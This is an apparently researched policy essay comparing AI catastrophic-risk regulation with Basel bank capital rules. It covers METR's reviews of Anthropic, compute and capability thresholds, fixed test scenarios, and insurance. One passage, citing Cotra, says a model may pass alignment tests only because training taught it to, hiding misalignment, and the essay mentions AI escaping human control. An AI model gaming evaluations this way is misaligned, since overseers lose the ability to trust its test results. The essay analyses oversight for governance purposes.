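METR had much better access for its next review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with this access, METR could not determine whether they had. A threshold written as a probability would likely be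 even harder to check.

Readers cannot repeat the assessment. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which of them depended on redacted evidence. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

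### Invited reviewers and bank supervisors

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The arrangement with METR began in October. Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

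Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banking. He argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

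These ties are a reason for caution about any panel of AI experts, since the people who know most about frontier systems often work for the developers or alongside people who do. But METR has published blunt criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that friendship doesn't decide its conclusions. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR can publish its opinion, but it needs the company's continued goodwill to form the next one, and it has none of a bank supervisor's powers to demand records, refuse to approve a model or raise the capital requirement.

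| | AMA banks | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms to compare | 42 in the Basel Committee's survey | Four in METR's 2026 pilot |
| Pooled evidence | About 350,000 losses with known costs | Incident lists that rarely include costs |
| Form of the result | An amount of money | Usually a rating in words |
| Who checks it | Supervisors with legal powers | Mostly reviewers whom the developer admits |
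| Effect of a higher estimate | More capital | Usually no automatic cost |
| Who bears the harm | Shareholders first | Mostly outsiders |

Even with legal powers and dozens of banks to compare, supervisors could not determine the correct 99.9th-percentile loss for a bank. A regulator would learn less from comparing AI developers because there are so few of them. If one developer's risk estimate is a tenth of those from three others, that developer may have better safeguards or a more lenient risk model, and three figures are little evidence of what is normal. The developers also use many of the same tests, so their estimates could agree because they share a mistake.

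Even the company can miss some mistakes. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. It then revised one of its earlier ratings for chemical and biological risk. Any model that assumed the classifiers worked as intended would have understated the risk for the whole period, however carefully the modeller had chosen the other inputs.

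### Ways to make the figures more trustworthy

A regulator could remove some of the variation by setting common scenarios that specify the attacker, the target, the period and the harm. Every developer would then estimate the risk from its own system. The Federal Reserve does something similar when it prescribes a recession for banks' stress tests. Two developers who chose freely from SaferAI's 560 possible cyber scenarios might have none in common. With shared scenarios, more of the difference between their figures would come from their systems and safeguards. However, developers might concentrate on the risks in the scenarios and neglect the others.

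One assessor could also examine several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using one assessor reduces differences in method and strictness, but anything the assessor tends to miss affects every result, much as a regulator's wrong choice of σ would have affected every bank.

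Independent modellers would weaken the motive to prefer a low figure, provided the developer doesn't choose them. Suppose three competent modellers would estimate a risk at one, three and nine in 10,000. A developer that can ask all three and hire one will be tempted to hire the one with the lowest estimate. The regulator could prevent this by appointing a modeller at random and paying them from an industry levy. The modeller would still depend on the developer for evidence about its systems, so the regulator would need the power to demand that evidence.

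If developers keep making their own risk estimates, an auditor could examine how they arrived at them. A rule could require a developer to register its model, its panel of experts and its treatment of outliers before it sees the result, and to record any model it rejects. The auditor could then find the missing ninth expert or a miscounted survey answer. These checks should not depend on someone asking for them. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

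Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is enough to audit yet. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. An auditor can verify how many of a model's actions the company monitored, but cannot verify a claim that there is a 1% chance of hidden misalignment. Auditors would therefore catch careless and selective work well before they could certify a probability.

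Cotra proposes making the evidence itself more open, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Developers have some good reasons to resist, since the details may help attackers get around safeguards or rivals copy training methods. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure. A regulator might see everything, approved reviewers most of it, and the public a summary. The public would still have to trust the regulator about the rest, but the regulator could say whether the undisclosed evidence makes the risk look higher or lower, as METR did for Anthropic's monitoring.

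## What would a standardised alternative to AI risk models look like?

A regulator that can't verify a developer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe could base its rules on something easier to measure. The Basel Committee used a bank's income and past losses, which banks already recorded. AI regulators have no equivalent, because a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its systems are, and there are no past losses to average for the worst harms.

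The table compares four substitutes, using the questions that critics asked about the bank formula.

| Basis of the rule | Does it track risk? | Can developers game it? | Does it reward better safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Yes, by getting more from a smaller training run | No |
| Capability thresholds | Better, but they cover only part of the risk | Yes, especially if developers write the thresholds | Only up to the required level |
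| Fixed scenarios | Yes, within the scenario | Yes, by preparing for a known scenario | Yes |
| Insurance or reserves | Only if insurers can price the risk | Yes, by putting risky work in a company with few assets | Only if premiums depend on safeguards |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

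6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are pieces of text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI arrives at the same figure.

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts later fine-tuning toward the total and limits the main duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate (2026) published amendments to the RAISE Act with California's compute and revenue thresholds, and the governor signed them in March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls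 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

These laws use compute only to decide which developers have duties. The bank formula converts size into an amount of capital, so it could replace a risk model. A developer above a compute threshold still has to assess its risks in some other way.

The threshold also goes out of date quickly, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that now takes 10^26 operations would drop below the EU's threshold in just over two years at the slowest of these rates, and in less than seven months at the fastest. If training a dangerous model eventually took only one consumer graphics card, regulators could hardly enforce any compute limit.

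As leading developers keep training larger models, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer the most advanced. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above 10^25 operations and couldn't rule out another 22. The EU's Code of Practice was drafted on the assumption that its strictest duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates of hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^25 in October.

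A developer can also improve a system without using much more training compute. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways:

- let the model do more computation for each answer, or generate many answers and keep the best
- train a smaller model to imitate a larger one
- fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training

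Using more computation per answer is getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Suppose an attacker can afford one attempt at a task, with a 5% chance of success. At that rate, the same money would buy 13 attempts a year later. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%, almost ten times higher, even if nobody has trained a larger model.

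A compute threshold gives no credit for safeguards either, since developers of two models trained with the same compute have the same duties even if one model is far better protected against misuse. However, developers know before training whether the law will apply, so compute is a reasonable first filter, provided regulators keep adjusting the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider how simple a definition is and whether outsiders can verify it, two qualities that the Basel Committee also wanted.

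### Capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards. Before releasing a system that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer might have to strengthen its defences against theft and block certain requests.

Better algorithms don't weaken this rule, because the tests measure what the system can do, regardless of how much compute it used. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The spokesperson added that the EU's AI Office can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

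The present thresholds are not standardised. California requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them write the definitions and change them, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A regulator could set a common threshold instead. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining several benchmarks into one score. The weights would come from principal components analysis, a statistical method for finding the combination of results that best captures the differences between models. If the weights were 40%, 35% and 25%, a model scoring 80, 60 and 70 would get 70.5. The regulator would then compare that score with a cut-off based on a reference model.

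Such a score is easy to compare between developers, but the proposed benchmarks test general abilities such as mathematics, science and programming. A model could do well on them without being much use to an attacker, and another could be dangerous because of one specialised skill. Tests of dangerous skills are more relevant, but they still measure only what the system can do. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that a developer can underestimate a risk by ignoring attackers' motives, or overestimate it by ignoring the obstacles society puts in their way.

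Tests of a system's abilities also don't show how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a measure of "reach" for harms that matter mainly when a model is widely used, such as bias. This is probably the closest AI counterpart to a bank's business indicator, because both measure the volume of activity. Reach works much less well for catastrophic misuse, which a single user may be able to cause.

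Once a release decision depends on a common test, a developer could game it by training on similar questions or by not trying hard to find out what its system can do. The reward for safeguards also depends only on whether they meet the required standard. If the rule requires safeguards that stop 95% of dangerous requests, a developer gains a lot by improving from 94% to 95% but nothing by going on to 99%.

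### Fixed scenarios

Common scenarios would make developers' own estimates easier to compare, and could also form the basis of a binding rule. They would have to be as precise as the US government's terrorism questionnaire, in which it asks insurers to report property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation separately. Carpenter and colleagues quote its instruction that, for workers' compensation, insurers should assume medical costs for every employee in the affected area. With so much fixed in advance, two insurers' answers differ mostly because they have insured different things.

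An insurer can estimate its losses in a given scenario because it has a list of the buildings it covers. An AI developer has no list of the people who would use its system for an attack, so if the regulator asked for the total harm in a scenario, each developer would have to guess, and their estimates would vary again. The regulator should ask for something the developer can measure. For example, it could give independent testers a fixed budget and 1,000 attempts to get help with a specified cyberattack while all the safeguards are on. If one system gives useful help in 40 attempts and another in four, the regulator can compare them without estimating how many people would attempt an attack.

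Unlike the bank formula, this test directly rewards better safeguards. But a good result doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is low. If all 1,000 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. With 100,000 real attempts a year, that would mean up to 300 successes.

Developers would also learn to pass the test. A system could refuse every request in the published scenario but still help with a slightly different attack. A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly, though results from different years would then be harder to compare. Someone other than the developers should write the scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues also recommend working on several types of risk in parallel. Even with these measures, the test would not cover attacks that nobody had imagined.

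### Insurance and reserves

The law could instead require a developer to insure itself against harm to others or to hold money in reserve. US nuclear operators, for example, must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, they all contribute to a shared fund that brings the total cover to more than $15 billion.

Insurance has a clear advantage over a developer's own risk model because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect the developer and charge it less if its safeguards are better. A fixed reserve lacks this advantage because the developer has to hold the same amount however careful it is.

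But many insurers are trying to avoid AI losses. In late 2025 several US insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to let them sell business policies that exclude claims arising from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, however, sell cover for losses caused by faulty chatbots. These policies mostly concern businesses that use AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how insurers would treat a developer facing claims for a catastrophe.

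The possibility of many losses at once helps explain the caution. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million through an AI error. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the errors are independent, the total will rarely fall outside $70 million to $130 million. If all the companies use the same AI system, which fails for all of them at once, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 100.

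If the law required cover that insurers refused to sell, it would in effect ban frontier AI. The government could share the largest losses, as the United States has done for terrorism since insurers withdrew from that market after September 2001. Premiums would then no longer reflect those losses.

Any limit on the cover has a similar effect. An insurer that pays at most $1 billion will charge about the same for a system that could cause $1 billion of damage as for one that could cause $10 trillion, if the two disasters are equally likely. Mandatory insurance gives the job of estimating that likelihood to a company with a better motive, but insurers have as little data on rare catastrophes as everyone else.

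### Combining simple rules with risk models

A regulator could make a simple rule binding and use risk models only for review and setting priorities. For example, every system above a capability threshold would have to pass a fixed test of its safeguards. The regulator would use risk models to decide which scenarios to add to the test, which developers to inspect first and where better safeguards would help most. These decisions depend mainly on comparisons, so the models wouldn't need to estimate the absolute level of risk accurately. Banks' models have a similar role under Pillar 2, although a high estimate can still lead to a higher capital requirement.

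A regulator could also use the developer's own estimate, but with a floor. Suppose the standard rule requires safeguards that stop 95% of attacks in a fixed test. A developer that estimates 80% would be enough must still meet 95%, while one that estimates its system needs 99% must meet 99%. This limits the damage from an optimistic model. But the developer gains nothing from an honest high estimate, so it will tend to report that the floor is sufficient. The regulator could let a low estimate reduce the requirement by a limited amount, as Basel's output floor does, but this would bring back part of the motive to underestimate.

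Developers might also stop building good models if the models brought them little benefit. Basel's new market risk rules still let banks use their own models, but the Risk.net article *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction* reports that only four banks were known to be applying to do so as the rules came into force. An AI regulator that wants models for setting priorities should therefore require them instead of relying on a discount to make them worthwhile.

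Both designs need someone to keep a simple rule up to date, and Europe's record is not encouraging. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for technical standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. Even by the slowest estimate of progress, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 40-fold between the request and the first standard. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues add that most existing standards for AI risk management were written for narrower systems, and that researchers have no stable consensus on what should replace them.

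### Where the capital analogy fails

A bank's operational losses are sums of money, which its capital can absorb. The formula can therefore be badly wrong about the cause or likelihood of a loss and still protect depositors, as long as it requires enough capital.

Money can make up for some AI harms in the same way. A large developer could plausibly pay for an incident just over the $1 billion of property damage in California's definition of a catastrophe. But the definition also covers deaths and serious injuries, and a reserve could support survivors and families but not undo the deaths. A reserve of $100 billion would cover 1% of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and after a permanent loss of human control there might be nobody able to claim compensation.

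Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer out of their account of risk mitigation because it doesn't itself reduce harm. AI Frontiers likewise suggests that environmental risk management is a better guide than techniques designed to protect a particular person or company.

A financial requirement can also reduce risk before a loss occurs. A bank with too little capital has to raise more or take less risk, and a developer with its own money at stake has a reason to be careful. An insurer could prevent a release by refusing to cover a reckless developer. But the amount a developer can lose limits these benefits.

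For the worst harms, a required level of safeguards is a better counterpart to a capital requirement than a sum of money. Like capital, the safeguards have to be in place beforehand and allow a margin for error. But a bank that turns out to have too little capital can sometimes raise more after the loss, whereas a developer can't prevent a catastrophe by adding safeguards afterwards.
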